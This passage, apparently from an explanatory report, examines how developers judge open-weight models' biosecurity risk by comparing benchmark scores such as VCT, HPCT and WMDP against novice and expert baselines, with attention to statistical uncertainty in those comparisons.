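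Wallace and colleagues tested the larger model as released and a version that OpenAI had trained further to estimate the worst case. They compared both with experts, with o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table, which gives results for the further-trained version, shows how different the conclusion would have been if OpenAI had made only one of these comparisons.

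| Comparison | Result | Conclusion from this comparison alone |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on long-form questions about biological threats | Above the approximate expert score of 20% | The model can do a specialist's work |
| Experts on tacit knowledge | Above a strong expert (63%), below the consensus (80%) | Depends on the statistic |
| Experts on fixing protocols, open-ended | Below the median expert (42%) | The model cannot replace a specialist |
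| OpenAI's o3 | One point ahead on tacit knowledge, behind on OpenAI's other biology tests | It is no more dangerous than a model that OpenAI had judged to be below High |
| Other open-weight models | Slightly ahead or about level on most tests | It adds little to what people can already download |

The tacit knowledge result supplies the individual expert scores missing from the later reports that give only the 80% consensus score. Four-fifths of individual experts scored 63% or less, so the consensus was far above what a typical expert could do alone. Every model in the OpenAI card beat the strong individual expert's score of 63%, but none beat the consensus, so a reader who saw only the consensus score would think that experts were well ahead of the models.

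The median of 42% on the open-ended protocol questions supports the earlier estimate that GPT-6 Astra, which scored 41.4%, performed about as well as a typical PhD scientist.

Refusals can hide what a model knows, as they did when the released gpt-oss scored 0% on the long-form questions. But SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that many of the models that refused least were older or smaller.

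OpenAI concluded that even the further-trained model fell short of its High level, but none of the comparisons in the table includes novices, the group that level is about. Meta later measured gpt-oss-120b at 40.7% on the text questions in VCT, about eight times the 5.1% that Zhang and colleagues found for internet-only novices. On its own, that comparison would have suggested that the model adds a great deal to a web search.

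The comparison with o3 is only as reassuring as the judgement that o3 was below the High threshold. *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* gives gpt-oss about a 25% chance, and o3 a 35% chance, of seeming in retrospect to have met that threshold. It estimates that the release will save lives in the longer term but also cause perhaps 2,000 deaths through bioterrorism. These are one person's guesses, but they show how someone could accept OpenAI's scores and still be much less confident than OpenAI about what the scores mean.

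The comparison with other open-weight models depended on when it was made. SecureBio tested gpt-oss against DeepSeek R1-0528, then the most capable open-weight model available, and the further-trained version of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were released before the study was finished, and OpenAI found in its own follow-up tests that both were competitive with the further-trained gpt-oss. Within a few weeks, its small lead over existing models had shrunk to roughly zero.

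The test conditions mostly favoured gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues gave it extra training and web browsing but did not do the same for the three other models, so they underestimated those models' worst-case abilities. This strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little to the harm already possible with open models, and Wallace and colleagues describe the net new harm from the release as limited in the 2026 version of the study. The comparison does not show that the existing level of possible harm was acceptable.

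### What later open-weight models have changed

Reflection AI tested 13 large open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and its own Beam, on two of SecureBio's tests, HPCT and MBCT. All 13 beat the expert scores on both, so by November 2026, beating experts no longer distinguished one large open-weight model from another on these tests.

| Test | Experts | Lowest of 13 models | Highest of 13 models |
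|---|---|---|---|
| HPCT | 31% | 48.3% | 61% |
| MBCT | 33% | 43.2% | 59.3% |

OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss was close to other open models is now out of date. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 48.1% on HPCT, which would put it near the bottom of Reflection AI's group. The best open-weight model on the text questions in the revised VCT, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. That is about 16 points above Meta's figure for gpt-oss-120b on the original VCT, though the two versions differ.

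The same releases make CWM look weaker. Its HPCT score of 31.2% is 17 percentage points below the lowest score in Reflection AI's group. If Meta repeated its comparison with these newer models, it would have an even stronger case that CWM adds nothing to what is available. But on HPCT, CWM would still be level with experts and three times as accurate as internet-only novices.

Many of the newer models are too large to run on a home computer, so CWM should also be compared with models of similar size. SecureBio's public dashboard lists scores for models it tested under identical settings.

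Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach OpenAI's High level.

### The share of the novice-to-expert gap

A developer can combine the two human scores into one number by asking how far the model has moved from the novices towards the experts:

share of the gap = (model score − novice score) ÷ (expert score − novice score)

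A share of 0 means that the model scores the same as novices, and a share of 1 means that it scores the same as experts. For the hypothetical model with 15% on VCT, the share is

(15 − 5.1) ÷ (22.2 − 5.1) = 9.9 ÷ 17.1 ≈ 0.58.

The model has covered a little over half the distance. CWM's share is 1.09 on VCT and 1.01 on HPCT. The main advantage of the measure is that it shows CWM in almost the same position relative to people on both tests, even though its raw scores are 7 points apart.

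The share depends heavily on the expert score. The table shows the share if that score is five points lower or higher, or if the developer uses the 31% that OpenAI takes as the score of a strong expert.

| Expert score on VCT | Hypothetical model (15%) | CWM (23.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 17.2% | 0.82 | 1.55 |
| 22.2% | 0.58 | 1.09 |
| 27.2% | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 31% | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Shifts of this size are realistic. With 36 virologists and a standard deviation of about 11 points, the average has a 95% margin of error of nearly ±4 points. Using the 80th percentile instead of the average raises the baseline by almost 9 points. The hypothetical model could therefore be described as "most of the way to an expert" or "not yet halfway", depending on who took the test and how the developer summarised their scores.

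The novice score is just as important for a weak model. Zhang and colleagues' 5.1% could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 14%. The hypothetical model's share is 0.64 at 2% but only 0.12 at 14%. CWM's share changes much less, from 1.08 to 1.20, because a model that scores close to the experts has a share near 1 whatever the novices scored.

The model's own score is uncertain too. If the hypothetical model answered 101 questions, its 15% would have a margin of about ±7 points, so the share could range from 0.17 to 0.99. A developer who published 0.58 without this range would overstate its precision.

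The share also treats every percentage point as equally hard to gain, which is wrong near zero, as the earlier ability example showed. On the log-odds scale, which the Rasch model uses for ability, the hypothetical model is 0.71 of the way from novices to experts instead of 0.58.

The formula becomes unreliable when novices and experts score about the same, because it then divides by a number close to zero. This could easily happen on WMDP, where novices can find the questions online. Suppose novices with internet access scored 60% and experts scored 61%. A model that scored 65% would have a share of 5, and CWM, which scored 78.1%, would have a share of about 18. If the novices scored 62% instead, the model with 65% would have a share of −3, despite beating both groups. If both groups scored 61%, the share would be undefined.

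These numbers show that the test does not separate experts from novices with a search engine. It therefore cannot measure how close a model is to either group, and none of the numbers is useful for judging the model. A developer should calculate the share only when the gap between the two groups is clearly larger than its margin of error, and should print the three raw scores beside it.

### Which baseline suits which claim

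Developers and their critics make three claims about small models: that a model knows the material, that it adds to a web search, and that it replaces a specialist. The table applies these claims to the hypothetical model, CWM and gpt-oss-120b, using Meta's scores for the last two.

| Claim | Suitable baseline | Hypothetical model | CWM | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the material | Chance, then unaided novices | Yes, about 53% of WMDP biology | Yes, about 71% | Yes, about 82% |
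| It adds to a web search | Internet-only novices | Probably, by a narrow margin | Probably, on VCT and HPCT | Probably, on VCT and HPCT |
| It replaces a specialist | Experts in their own area | Not on VCT | Unclear | On VCT's text questions, but not on protocols |

The percentages in the first row are WMDP biology scores corrected for guessing. Making this claim requires no experts, but it is little evidence of what a model can do. In Meta's cybersecurity results, for example, Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's own larger model, had the highest of the four scores on the cybersecurity part of WMDP (70.5%) but solved the fewest practical hacking challenges (7 out of 40). The model with the lowest WMDP score, gpt-oss-120b (61.4%), solved the most (11 out of 40). The differences are small and there were only four models, but the WMDP scores did not help predict which model would do best in practice.

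The claim about web search requires novices who answered the same questions as the model. The hypothetical model's 15% is three times the novices' 5.1%, but if the novices' score comes from about 60 attempts and the model's from 101 questions, the 10-point lead has a margin of error of about ±9 points. CWM's lead of nearly 19 points is much less likely to be due to chance. Even a clear lead shows only that the model could help novices, since they may not be able to get the same answers from it.

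A score also doesn't measure what a model knows about subjects the test leaves out. Amazon's written tests for Nova 2.0 Lite covered biology and chemistry. Krishna and colleagues report that a separate trial with nearly 800 participants found a meaningful benefit in planning radiological attacks, though the model remained below Amazon's overall threshold. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring, which the developer of an open-weight model could not do after release.

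The most demanding claim is that a model replaces a specialist, and anyone making it should name the task. Meta reports a margin of ±8.3 points for gpt-oss-120b's VCT score, so even the low end, about 32%, is above OpenAI's figure for a strong expert. This is good evidence that the model can match virologists on written troubleshooting questions that list possible answers. However, it fell below the median expert when it had to explain for itself what had gone wrong with a procedure.

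A developer who wants to claim the opposite, that a model *cannot* replace a specialist, needs the model's whole range to be below the expert score. CWM's range on VCT is about 18% to 30%, which includes the virologists' 22.2%, so the test supports neither claim. The hypothetical model's range ends at about 22%, just below the virologists' average, and a margin of error of a few points in that average would leave the question open for that model too.
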